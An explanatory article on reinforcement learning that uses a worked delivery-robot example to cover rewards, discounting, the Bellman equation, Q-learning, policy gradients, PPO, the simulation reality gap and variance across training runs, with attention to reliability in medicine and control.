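# Reinforcement learning and the reliability of its uses in medicine, navigation and control

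## Agent, environment, reward and policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions to choose from the results of its earlier actions. After each action the system receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts how it chooses to collect more reward over time. Supervised learning, the more familiar branch, uses examples that people have already marked with the right answer, whereas a reinforcement learning system receives only a measure of how well its own choice turned out. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play games better than human champions, recommend drug doses, steer balloons in the stratosphere, fly racing drones, shape the plasma in a fusion reactor and cool buildings.

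A program cannot practise on patients as freely as it can on a game, where losing a million times does no harm. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds that the best-known successes share two features. The system could practise at length in the setting where it would work, or in an accurate simulation of it, and that setting hardly changed afterwards. The paper's example is a program that beat champion human players at Gran Turismo, a realistic car-racing game, after training entirely in simulation and with no further learning once it raced. Most medical and many physical uses lack one or both features, so their designers have to work from a substitute, such as an imperfect simulator, old records or a small number of careful trials. The reliability of the result depends on how well the substitute matches the real setting.

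### The interaction loop

The agent is the part of the system that chooses actions, and the environment is everything it interacts with. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, describe their interaction as a loop. At step t, the agent receives a description of the environment's state, Sₜ, and uses it to select an action, Aₜ. One step later, it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, and a description of the new state, Sₜ₊₁. A run therefore produces the sequence S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂ and so on. A step can last a millisecond, or half a day if the system decides twice daily. Control engineers call the agent the controller, the environment the plant and the action the control signal.

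The boundary between agent and environment usually lies inside the machine. In Sutton and Barto's textbook, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment. This includes a robot's motors, joints and sensors. It also includes the calculation of the reward, even if that runs on the same chip as the agent, because it defines the task. An agent may know a lot about the environment it doesn't fully control, and even complete knowledge may not be enough, just as someone can understand exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. In the textbook's example of a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make useful chemicals, the agent sets target temperatures and stirring rates, and lower-level controllers drive the heaters and motors to meet them. Those controllers are part of the agent's environment, so if one fails, the environment has changed.

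A state, in the strict sense, is a description of the environment with enough information to predict what will follow from each action. An observation is what the agent measures, and it may contain less information. For example, a thermometer reading is an observation of a vat, and a blood test result is an observation of a patient.

The definitions in this section use one example, a delivery robot that has to cross a workshop. The short route takes one step and crosses a slippery patch. The robot arrives with probability 0.9 and receives a reward of 10, or falls with probability 0.1 and receives −20. The long route is safe but takes two steps. The first gives a reward of −1, for the battery charge it uses, and the second reaches the destination and gives 10. The states are "start", "halfway" (on the long route) and "end", which covers both arriving and falling. At the start the robot chooses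 between the two routes, and at the halfway point it can only go on.

### Reward, return and discount

The reward is always a single number, even when the designer cares about many things. This relies on what Sutton and Barto call the "reward hypothesis", the assumption that whatever people mean by a goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of these numbers. The assumption is easy to accept for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but harder to apply in a hospital, where somebody has to put survival, side effects and length of stay on one scale before learning can begin.

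The agent's aim is to maximise the sum of rewards over time, and the name for that sum is the return. Later rewards usually count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and as γ approaches 1 the agent gives more weight to later rewards. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step, for ever, gives a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The designer can leave out the discount when a task consists of separate runs that always end, such as games or trips through a maze.

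Gazi and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the process continues after each step rather than stopping for good. Under this interpretation, the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted sum, and the process lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. An agent that makes one decision a day at γ = 0.9 is in effect planning for about ten days. That may suit an acute illness but be far too short for a chronic one, so choosing γ is partly a medical judgement.

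For the robot, the expected return of the short route is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. With γ = 0.9, the long route returns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the robot should take the long route. For any discount γ, the long route returns 10γ − 1, which exceeds 7 only if γ is above 0.8. If the designer chose γ = 0.7, the long route would return 6, and the robot would take the short route over the slippery patch.

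### Policies, values and the Bellman equation

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The value of a state under a policy, vπ(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent follows the policy from then on. The value of an action, qπ(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. A value is always defined for a particular policy. If the robot chose its route by tossing a fair coin at the start, the value of the start would be 7.5, halfway between the returns of the two routes.

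The standard mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In its finite form it consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a finite set of possible rewards and one function,

p(s′, r | s, a),

which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ with reward r. The robot's MDP fits on a few lines. From the start, the short route leads to the end with reward 10 with probability 0.9, and to the end with reward −20 with probability 0.1. The long route leads to the halfway point with reward −1 for certain. From there, going on leads to the end with reward 10, again for certain.

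The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the present state and action are known, earlier states and actions don't help predict what comes next. As Sutton and Barto observe, this is best understood as a requirement on the description rather than on the world. The state has to include everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's wheels stay wet for an hour after it crosses a puddle, and wet wheels slip more often, then its position alone is no longer a state, but its position together with the condition of its wheels may be.

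An optimal policy is one whose expected return, from every state, is at least as high as that of any other policy. Every finite MDP has at least one. Write v∗(s) for the value of state s under such a policy. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which takes its name from the American mathematician Richard Bellman:

v∗(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) × ( r + γ v∗(s′) )

where the sum Σ runs over all next states and rewards. In words, a state is worth as much as the best action available in it, and an action is worth its expected reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. The unknown v∗ stands on both sides, so there is one equation for each state and as many unknowns as equations. With γ below 1, a finite MDP has exactly one solution.

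For the robot, we can solve it backwards. Nothing more happens at the end, so v∗(end) = 0. From the halfway point the robot collects 10 and stops, so v∗(halfway) = 10. At the start, the two actions are worth q∗(start, short) = 7 and q∗(start, long) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so v∗(start) is the larger, 8. The long route is worth more despite its immediate reward of −1 because its value includes the discounted value of the halfway point. An agent with the correct values can therefore act well in the long run by comparing actions just one step ahead. If it has a table of q∗, it can do this without knowing p.

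Solving the equation exactly requires an accurate model of the environment, enough computing power and states with the Markov property, and Sutton and Barto say that these conditions rarely hold in practice. Backgammon meets the first and third conditions, but it has about 10²⁰ states, and they estimate that an exact solution would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Designers therefore use approximations, which are usually most accurate in the states the agent meets often. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built in the early 1990s, played with exceptional skill, but Sutton and Barto acknowledge that it may have chosen badly in a large fraction of all positions, ones that never arise in games against experts. Those errors are harmless in backgammon, but on a road or in an intensive care unit, the unusual states are often the ones in which a bad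 action does the most damage.

### A wrong model and a wrong reward

Now suppose the designer trains the robot in a simulator that sets the probability of a fall on the short route too low, at 0.02. The short route then appears to be worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4, which is more than 8, so the best policy in the simulator is to take it. On the real floor that policy earns 7. The difference between a simulator and the real system is called the reality gap. More training or a better algorithm would not close it here, because the policy is already optimal for the simulator. A test in the same simulator would not reveal the problem either, because it would show an average return of 9.4.

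A model's error does harm when it changes which action ranks highest, so the size of the error is only part of the matter. If the simulator's fall probability is p, the short route seems to be worth 10 − 30p, which equals 8 when p is one in fifteen, or about 0.067. A simulator that put the probability at 0.08 would also be wrong, by a fifth, but the robot would still choose correctly. An overall accuracy figure of, say, 95 per cent does not show whether the simulator's errors change the choice of action.

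The second mistake can happen without a simulator. Suppose the designer knows the true fall probability but forgets to penalise falls, so that a fall gives a reward of 0. The short route is now worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the robot takes it. With a penalty of c, the short route is worth 9 − 0.1c, so the robot still takes it for any penalty below 10, even one the designer chose carefully.

| What the designer assumes | Short route seems worth | Long route seems worth | Robot takes | True worth of that choice |
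|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right model, right reward | 7 | 8 | long | 8 |
| Fall probability 0.02 instead of 0.1 | 9.4 | 8 | short | 7 |
| No penalty for falls | 9 | 8 | short | 7 |

The two mistakes lead to the same behaviour, but a trial on the real floor distinguishes them. A robot trained in the faulty simulator with the correct reward will earn about 7 instead of the 9.4 its designer expected, which shows that something is wrong. The robot trained with the faulty reward will earn about 9, as its designer expected. Its score leaves out falls, just as the reward does, so someone has to count the falls to detect the mistake.

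A reward of this kind is a proxy reward, a measurable number that stands in for what the designer wants but can diverge from it, as it has in experiments on insulin dosing. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want done, not their ideas about how to do it. If a chess program earned reward for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Leaving something out of the reward can cause just as much trouble. In one of the textbook's exercises, a maze robot receives 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. It never gets faster, because a slow escape earns as much as a quick one. Giving the robot a reward of −1 for every step before it escapes fixes this.

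### Hidden states and one-step problems

The robot's fall probability of 0.1 may be an average over conditions the robot cannot see. Suppose the floor is wet on half of all days, and the robot falls with probability 0.2 when it is wet and never when it is dry. The short route is then worth 10 on a dry day and 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on a wet one. A robot that can tell wet days from dry ones would take the short route on dry days and the long route on wet ones, for an average of 9. If it cannot tell, its best choice is always to take the long route, which is worth 8.

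The model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Gazi and colleagues describe it as an ordinary MDP with hidden states, in which the agent receives at each step an observation Oₜ that carries partial or noisy information about the state Sₜ. The agent can still act sensibly by tracking the probability of each hidden state. If the robot assigns probability w to the floor being wet, the short route is worth 10 − 6w, and the robot should take it when w is below one third. In a POMDP, an action can also be worth taking only for the information it provides. If looking at the floor carried a reward of −0.5 and took no time, the robot should look first, because its average would rise from 8 to 8.5.

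Defining the state as the whole history of observations, actions and rewards always turns a POMDP into an MDP, because the Markov property then holds automatically. Gazi and colleagues note that such a state may be far too large to work with. In practice, designers keep a summary, perhaps the last few measurements or a running average, and hope that it preserves whatever matters. This is a serious weakness in medicine. A patient's record holds only what the staff measured and wrote down, so if a doctor chose a treatment partly because the patient looked grey and didn't record it, no summary of the record can recover that information.

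The other variant, the contextual bandit, is a simpler problem. The agent sees a situation (the context), takes one action and receives one reward, and its action does not influence later situations. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Formally, it is a single-step MDP, so the agent has no later consequences to estimate and needs much less data to learn.

The simplification is safe only if actions do not affect later situations. If we treat each of the robot's steps as a separate bandit problem, the short route has an average reward of 7 and the first step of the long route has a reward of −1, so the robot takes the short route. The same objection applies to a health app that decides several times a day whether to send a prompt. Each prompt may raise the user's activity within the hour and so look like a success, even if the accumulated prompts lead the user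 to delete the app. Gazi and colleagues mention complete disengagement as a real risk of badly delivered prompts, and a pure bandit model cannot represent that risk.

### Optimal control and the origins of the field

Optimal control, which is older than reinforcement learning, also concerns choosing actions over time. The designer looks for the control signal that minimises the total cost of a system's behaviour. A cost is a negative reward, so minimising total cost is the same as maximising total reward, and what control engineers call the cost-to-go of a state is its value with the sign reversed. *Reinforcement learning for control* (Buşoniu, de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) describes the field to control engineers as a set of algorithms that search for optimal controllers. Bertsekas, in *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, treats reinforcement learning as a form of dynamic programming in which an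 approximation replaces the optimal cost-to-go.

Bellman developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. According to his principle of optimality, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be optimal for the state that decision produced. One can therefore work backwards from the end, as with the robot. The method needs the function p, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state, which Bellman called the "curse of dimensionality". If the designer knows p and the problem is small, no learning is needed. Reinforcement learning is for the remaining cases, and uses experience, in the form of observed states, actions and rewards, instead of p.

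The calculation is easy at any realistic size for one important class of problems, linear-quadratic control. The next state is a linear function of the present state and action, xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ, and the cost is quadratic, so it penalizes large deviations and control efforts disproportionately. The best policy is then also linear, uₜ = −Kxₜ, and the designer can compute the matrix K directly from the model and the cost. Many systems behave almost linearly near their normal operating point, where this simple rule is often hard to beat.

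Model predictive control, or MPC, covers a wider range of systems. At every step the controller measures the current state and uses an explicit model to predict the results of different action sequences over a limited period. It picks the sequence with the lowest cost that respects the stated limits, for example on temperature or speed, carries out only the first action, and then measures and plans again. Replanning corrects for disturbances because each new plan starts from the system's measured state, but it does not by itself correct errors in the model. If the delivery robot planned this way using a model in which the probability of a fall was 0.02, it would take the short route, as the trained robot did, and a rule against routes with a fall probability above 0.05 would not stop it.

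In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) distinguish tracking problems, in which the system has to follow a given path or hold a given level, from optimal control problems, in which the designer can state only the objective. The designer of a walking robot, for example, can ask it to go forward, stay upright and not break, but can't specify in advance how each limb should move. They concede that tracking is easier to analyse and gives more reliable controllers in many applications. When the designer has no good model, an indirect method estimates one from data and computes the controls from it, while a direct method learns the controls without a model. They class reinforcement learning as direct, and find it attractive because it takes far less computation at each step. They also note that the same algorithms can learn from hypothetical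 experience generated by a model. Training in a simulator works this way, and any error in the model then passes into the policy.

The idea of learning by trial and error came from psychology. In 1911 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike formulated his law of effect, which says that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat one followed by discomfort. Alan Turing sketched a machine based on this principle in 1948, and in the early 1960s Donald Michie used matchboxes and coloured beads to build one that learned noughts and crosses. Research then drifted towards supervised learning until Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, at the University of Massachusetts, took the subject up again around 1980. In 1983 they and Charles Anderson published an algorithm that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Christopher Watkins, then at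 Philips in England, read that paper in 1987. He recalls in *Turing Award 2025* that he could not see what theory explained the algorithm until he found a 1962 book on dynamic programming in the company library. The book assumed that the whole MDP was known. Watkins asked what a small animal living inside the MDP could learn if it met the states one at a time, and his answer, in his 1989 thesis, combined Bellman's equations with trial-and-error learning. ACM (2025), the professional body for computing, gave Barto and Sutton its 2024 Turing Award for developing the field's foundations.

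Watkins adds that the theory supplies only half of an algorithm, and that the other half is controlling exploration, which means trying actions whose results are still uncertain. Without a model, the delivery robot can learn how often it falls on the short route only by taking it, with a penalty of 20 for each fall. Twenty trips may not be enough, since there is a 12 per cent chance that the robot never falls on any of them. It would then estimate the value of the short route at 10.

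## How a policy is learned from experience

The simplest way for the delivery robot to learn from its trips is to keep a running estimate of what each route is worth and move it part of the way towards each new result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The step size α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.1 and the estimate for the short route is 7, its true value. If the robot falls and receives −20, the estimate drops to 7 + 0.1 × (−20 − 7) = 4.3. A safe arrival would have raised it to 7.3. A fall moves the estimate nine times as far as an arrival, but arrivals are nine times as common, so the changes balance at 7 in the long run.

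### Temporal-difference learning

The short route pays out in a single step, so its result is known at once. On a longer task the robot could wait for the end of each trip and use the full return as the result, as Monte Carlo methods do. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, does not wait. It takes the reward from one step, adds the discounted estimate for the next state, and treats the sum as the result:

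V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α [ Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ) ]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old estimate, and the quantity in square brackets is the TD error. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. It allows learning in the middle of a run, which matters for a plant that operates for years and never reaches a final return. It also pools experience across runs: if the robot already has a good value estimate for the halfway point from other trips, it can use that estimate immediately to evaluate a new path to that point.

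Q-learning, the method in Watkins's 1989 thesis, applies the same idea to the values of actions:

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α [ Rₜ₊₁ + γ max over a of Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ]

The Q-learning update replaces the Bellman optimality equation's sum over all possible steps with one observed step. The policy is to take, in each state, the action with the highest Q-value in the table.

Bootstrapping learns slowly when the reward comes late. The robot starts with estimates of 0 for the long route and for going on from the halfway point, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 as before. Its first three trips along the long route go as follows.

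| Trip | Update for the long route | Long route afterwards | Halfway point afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) | −0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.1 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1) | −0.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | −0.1 + 0.1 × (−1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1) | −0.019 | 2.71 |

The true value of the long route is 8, but its estimate is still below zero after three successful trips. The reward of 10 can raise the estimate for the start only after it has raised the halfway estimate. After n trips the long route's estimate is 8 − (8 + n) × 0.9ⁿ, which first passes 7, the true value of the short route, on trip 36. A Monte Carlo method with the same step size would use the full return of 8 on every trip and pass 7 on trip 20. Each further step between an action and its reward adds to the delay.

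### What the convergence theorem requires

*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that the table of Q-values converges to the optimal values with probability 1 under certain conditions. The environment must be a finite MDP with bounded rewards, and the agent must keep a separate entry for every pair of state and action and try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes for each pair must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, so that the estimate can move any distance, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, so that chance fluctuations die out.

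A step size of 1/(n + 1) on the nth try meets the last condition, but a constant step size of 0.1 does not. With the constant step size, four safe arrivals in a row raise the short route's estimate from 7 to 8.03, which is above the long route's true value. A fall then lowers the estimate again, so the robot would keep switching routes forever.

For the proof, Watkins and Dayan imagine writing each step of experience on a card and stacking the cards in order. They use this deck to construct an artificial decision process that works down through the cards and replays old steps at random. The Q-table holds exactly the optimal values of this artificial process. As the deck grows, the artificial process approaches the real environment, so the table's values approach the real optimal values.

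The theorem holds even when the agent follows one policy while its updates estimate the value of another. Methods that allow this, such as Q-learning, are called off-policy. On-policy methods learn about the policy in use, including its exploratory mistakes. The theorem gives no speed of convergence, and it requires endless trials in every state, which no hospital could provide. Watkins and Dayan point out that this requirement is hard to relax, because with random outcomes no method could guarantee an optimal policy with fewer trials.

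### Neural networks in place of the table

A table cannot hold an entry for every possible camera image or combination of blood test results, so designers replace it with a neural network. The network is a function with many adjustable parameters θ (theta) that computes an estimate Q(s, a; θ) for any state, including states the agent has never met. Updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, so the theorem's assumption of separate entries no longer holds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists the belief that the table's guarantee also applies to neural networks among the field's common pitfalls.

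The estimates can settle on slightly wrong values or, worse, grow without limit. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning in games, attributes this instability to the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which Sutton and Barto call the "deadly triad". It traces the discovery to 1997 work by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy.

Value estimates can diverge even with only two states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives an example in which the first state always leads to the second, the second leads back to itself, every reward is 0 and the discount factor is 0.99. The true value of both states is therefore 0. Suppose a program stores a single number θ and values the first state at θ and the second at 2θ, which would be exactly right at θ = 0. With a step size of 0.1, an update in the first state multiplies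 θ by 1 + 0.1 × (0.99 × 2 − 1) = 1.098, and an update in the second multiplies it by 0.996. An agent acting in this environment would spend nearly all its time in the second state, so θ would shrink to 0. But if 99 per cent of the data come from the first state, as in the lecture note, a hundred updates multiply θ by more than 10,000. This happens even though every observation is correct, because the data contain the states in different proportions from those in which the process visits them.

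The best-known attempt to tame the problem is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe (2025), in *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems*, give its training rule, which adjusts θ to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a; θ) and the target

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

Here θ⁻ is an older copy of the parameters, which the program updates only occasionally so that the target stays fixed while the network moves towards it. DQN also stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. These practical fixes often work, but they lack the guarantee that holds for the table. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a version of Q-learning with a target copy and a cap on the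 estimates that is provably stable, but only for linear functions and only up to the approximation error. It adds that theorists still do not fully understand how Q-learning behaves with function approximation.

The maximum in the target causes another error, overestimation. Suppose two actions are both worth 7, and their estimates are independent, each equally likely to be 6 or 8. The larger estimate is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 7.5. Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states. A later algorithm called TD3 counters this by training two networks and using the lower of their estimates, as Ter and colleagues explain.

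### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy itself. Suppose the robot makes one choice per trip, and its policy π(a) depends on parameters θ. The expected return is

J(θ) = Σ π(a) q(a)

where the sum runs over the actions and q(a) is the value of each. To raise J, we want its gradient ∇J, which gives the direction in which θ should move. Only π depends on θ, so ∇J = Σ ∇π(a) q(a). Multiplying and dividing each term by π(a), and using the fact that ∇π(a)/π(a) is the gradient of log π(a), gives

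∇J = Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) q(a)

This is an average over actions that the policy chooses, so the robot can estimate it by acting. After each trip, the robot multiplies the return G by ∇log π(A), where A is the action it took, and moves θ a little in that direction, so actions with high returns become more probable.

The argument extends to runs of many steps. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. The agent therefore needs no model of the environment. It can also handle continuous actions, such as a steering angle, which are awkward for Q-learning because it must find the maximum over all actions.

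The weakness of this method is that estimates from single trips are noisy. Let p be the probability of the long route, with p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) and θ = 0, so that p = 0.5. The expected return is 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p, and its gradient with respect to θ is p(1 − p) = 0.25, which correctly favours the long route. A single trip gives an estimate of 8 × 0.5 = 4 for the long route, 10 × (−0.5) = −5 for a safe arrival on the short route, or −20 × (−0.5) = 10 for a fall. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average 0.25, but their standard deviation is about 4.9, so the robot needs nearly 390 trips to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient.

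Subtracting a fixed number from every return can reduce the number of trips needed. It leaves the average contribution unchanged because the probabilities always sum to 1. Subtracting 7.5, the value of the start under this policy, makes the three contributions 0.25, −1.25 and 13.75. They still average 0.25, and the number of trips needed falls to about 160. An action's advantage is its value minus the state's value. Here it is 0.5 for the long route and −0.5 for the short one.

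Actor-critic methods learn the number to subtract from the return. The actor is the policy, and the critic is an estimate of state values that learns by TD. After each step, the TD error serves as an estimate of the advantage. If the step turned out better than the critic predicted, the actor makes that action more probable. The agent can therefore learn before the run ends, and its updates are less noisy. But errors in the critic's estimates can push the policy in the wrong direction. If the critic values the start at 7.5 but still has 0 for the halfway point, the first step of the long route produces an error of −1 + 0 − 7.5 = −8.5, and the actor makes that step less probable even though the long route is better.

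### Proximal policy optimisation

A large step on noisy data can ruin a policy, and a ruined policy then collects poor data for the next step. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, limits the damage and has become a standard choice in robotics. It compares the new policy with the one that gathered the data through the ratio ρ = π_new(a | s)/π_old(a | s). With A as the estimated advantage and a typical clipping range of 0.2, it maximises the average of

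min( ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

where the clip function replaces values of ρ below 0.8 by 0.8 and values above 1.2 by 1.2. Suppose the robot takes each route with probability 0.5 and falls on the short one. The estimated advantage is −20 − 7.5 = −27.5, a strong push away from that route. Once the probability of the short route has dropped to 0.4, the ratio is 0.8, and this fall gives no reason to lower it any further. If other data had raised the probability to 0.7, the minimum would select the unclipped term and the fall would still push it down. The clip therefore blocks moves that go too far in the direction the data suggest, but never blocks a correction. It is a limit on incentives only, since updates from other data can still carry the probability past 0.4.

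The clip may not explain most of PPO's success. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) cites Engstrom and colleagues, who attributed most of PPO's lead over its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), to details of the code. The paper's own 250,000 experiments in five simulated control tasks supported this view. The experimenters were surprised to find that the spread of actions the untrained policy starts with also mattered.

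### Exploration

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate may never discover a better one. If the robot starts with estimates of 7 for the short route and 0 for the long one, it keeps taking the short route until it falls several times within a few trips. Three falls in a row would lower the short route's estimate to −0.3.

The simplest remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. At ε = 0.1 the robot takes the long route on one trip in twenty. The 36 long-route trips needed to raise the estimate above 7 would then take about 720 trips in all, with about 68 falls along the way, although a cluster of falls would make the robot switch sooner. Those falls are harmless in a simulator, but on a real floor each one damages a robot, and most only confirm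 what it has already learned.

Other methods choose trials more carefully. If every estimate starts too high, the agent tries each action until the results lower that action's estimate. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus to the return for keeping the policy random, so the agent does not settle on one action too early. Thompson sampling, which suits health apps with few users, chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. None of these methods can identify dangerous trials beforehand. Where a bad action can injure someone, designers restrict the choice to actions they already consider acceptable, so the policy can be no better than the best of those actions.

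### Live systems, records and simulators

An agent can gather its experience in three settings. In online learning, it learns while acting on the real system, so its data come from the right environment. Its errors also tend to correct themselves. For example, a robot that overrates the short route takes it again, soon falls, and lowers its estimate. However, such errors can do damage, and learning takes a long time. Ter and colleagues note that most algorithms need millions of steps, which wears out hardware.

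In offline learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of records. This is stricter than off-policy learning, in which the agent may still be collecting data. If the records hold only twenty lucky trips on the short route, as in the previous section, no later trip will correct the estimate of 10. Watkins and Dayan pointed out in 1992 that an agent that replays the same steps endlessly finds the best policy for its sample, not for the environment that produced the sample.

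Actions absent from the records are even more dangerous. If every driver in the workshop took the long route, the records contain nothing about the short one, and a neural network will guess its value. Since the policy takes the action with the highest estimate, it tends to choose actions whose values were guessed too high. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the actions in the records, or lower the estimated value of unfamiliar ones. The designers cannot test the resulting policy by running it, so they have to judge it from the same records by off-policy evaluation, which has its own difficulties.

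A simulator can produce as much experience as the computer allows without anyone getting hurt, but it introduces a reality gap. According to Ter and colleagues, the gap comes from differences between the simulator and the real machine in dynamics, sensors, friction and delay, and even small model errors can make a policy unstable on the real machine. Designers can improve the simulator, for example by fitting its errors to data from real flights. They can also use domain randomisation, which trains one policy on many versions of the simulator with different friction, masses or delays, in the hope that the real system resembles one of them.

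Suppose the robot's designer draws a new fall probability for every simulated trip, anywhere between 0 and 0.2, instead of fixing it at 0.02. The average is 0.1, so the short route seems to be worth 7 and the robot learns to take the long one, which is right for the real floor. If the designer draws from 0 to 0.12 instead, the average is 0.06, the short route seems to be worth 8.2, and the robot takes it. This policy is wrong even though the range includes the true probability of 0.1, because training optimises the average over the simulators and the real floor is only one of them. The wider range would also have produced the wrong policy if the real fall probability had been 0.02, because the robot would have earned 8 on the long route when the short one was worth 9.4.

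A policy with memory can do better by working out which version it is in. The unknown fall probability is a hidden state, so training becomes a POMDP, and a robot that detected its wheels slipping could adapt its route. But randomisation does not cover an effect missing from every version, such as wheels that stay wet for an hour.

Ter and colleagues describe a scale for how far a robot policy has progressed from simulation to commercial use. A policy at level 0 has been tested only in simulation, at levels 1 and 2 in the laboratory, at level 3 in controlled real settings, and at level 4 in varied real settings. At level 5, it is a commercial product.

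### How much training runs differ

Two runs of the same program on the same task can produce a good policy and a useless one. Training uses random numbers to set the network's first parameters, to explore and to simulate chance events, and a single number called the seed determines the whole sequence. The seed usually matters little in supervised learning, but in reinforcement learning the policy also determines which data come next, so a small early difference can grow.

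Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) made the problem widely known in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A standard test gave p = 0.0016 for the difference, as if the groups had come from two different algorithms. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one such split proves that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. Scores also varied with the code used, as three published implementations of TRPO with the same network size scored 1,939, 834 and 205 on this task.

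At the time, the evidence for a new algorithm was usually no stronger than the results from one of those groups. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) reports that several well-known code collections included a search for the best seed. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a later analysis by Agarwal and colleagues found that researchers comparing average scores from five runs on a set of Atari games would mistake a worthless change for an improvement more than half the time.

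Practice has improved since. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) gives 5 to 20 runs as the current norm, usually with a mean and a standard deviation, but still calls reproducibility a significant concern. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds, the same ones for every variant, so that differences between seeds largely cancel out of the comparison. It also shows that even when all 50 runs succeed, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate of a new run is 92.9 to 100 per cent, so the failure rate could still be as high as one in fourteen.

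*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) reports the most thorough recent measurements, based on 100 training runs of each algorithm on each task. On pendulum-swingup, in which the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, 30 per cent of PPO's runs failed. An experimenter with only five runs would have a one-in-six chance of seeing no failures.

The comparison of algorithms uses the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' scores, as a share of the range of possible scores. The table gives the average gap over 21 simulated control tasks on which all four algorithms could learn something. TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 learn a model of the environment and plan ahead with it, much as model predictive control does.

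| Algorithm | Gap, whole training run | Gap, last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29% | 33% |
| SAC | 20% | 25% |
| TD-MPC | 12% | 11% |
| TD-MPC2 | 18% | 17% |

For PPO and SAC, the gap is wider at the end of training than over the whole run, so the runs differ in more than how fast they learn. In the supervised image-recognition experiments that Tanaka and Mahmood ran for comparison, the gap was never more than 5 per cent. Even TD-MPC, the steadiest of the four, could not learn some tasks. In 17 of 48, a run near the top of its range scored less than 200 out of 1,000.

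Published results can hide failed runs. Many papers report the standard error, which measures uncertainty about the average and shrinks as runs accumulate. With 100 runs, it is a tenth of the standard deviation, however many of the runs failed. The standard deviation is also a poor guide when most runs succeed and the rest collapse, because the band around the average can miss all the failed runs. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarter of runs before averaging. This makes comparisons between algorithms steadier, but it discards most of the failures that an engineer would want to know about.

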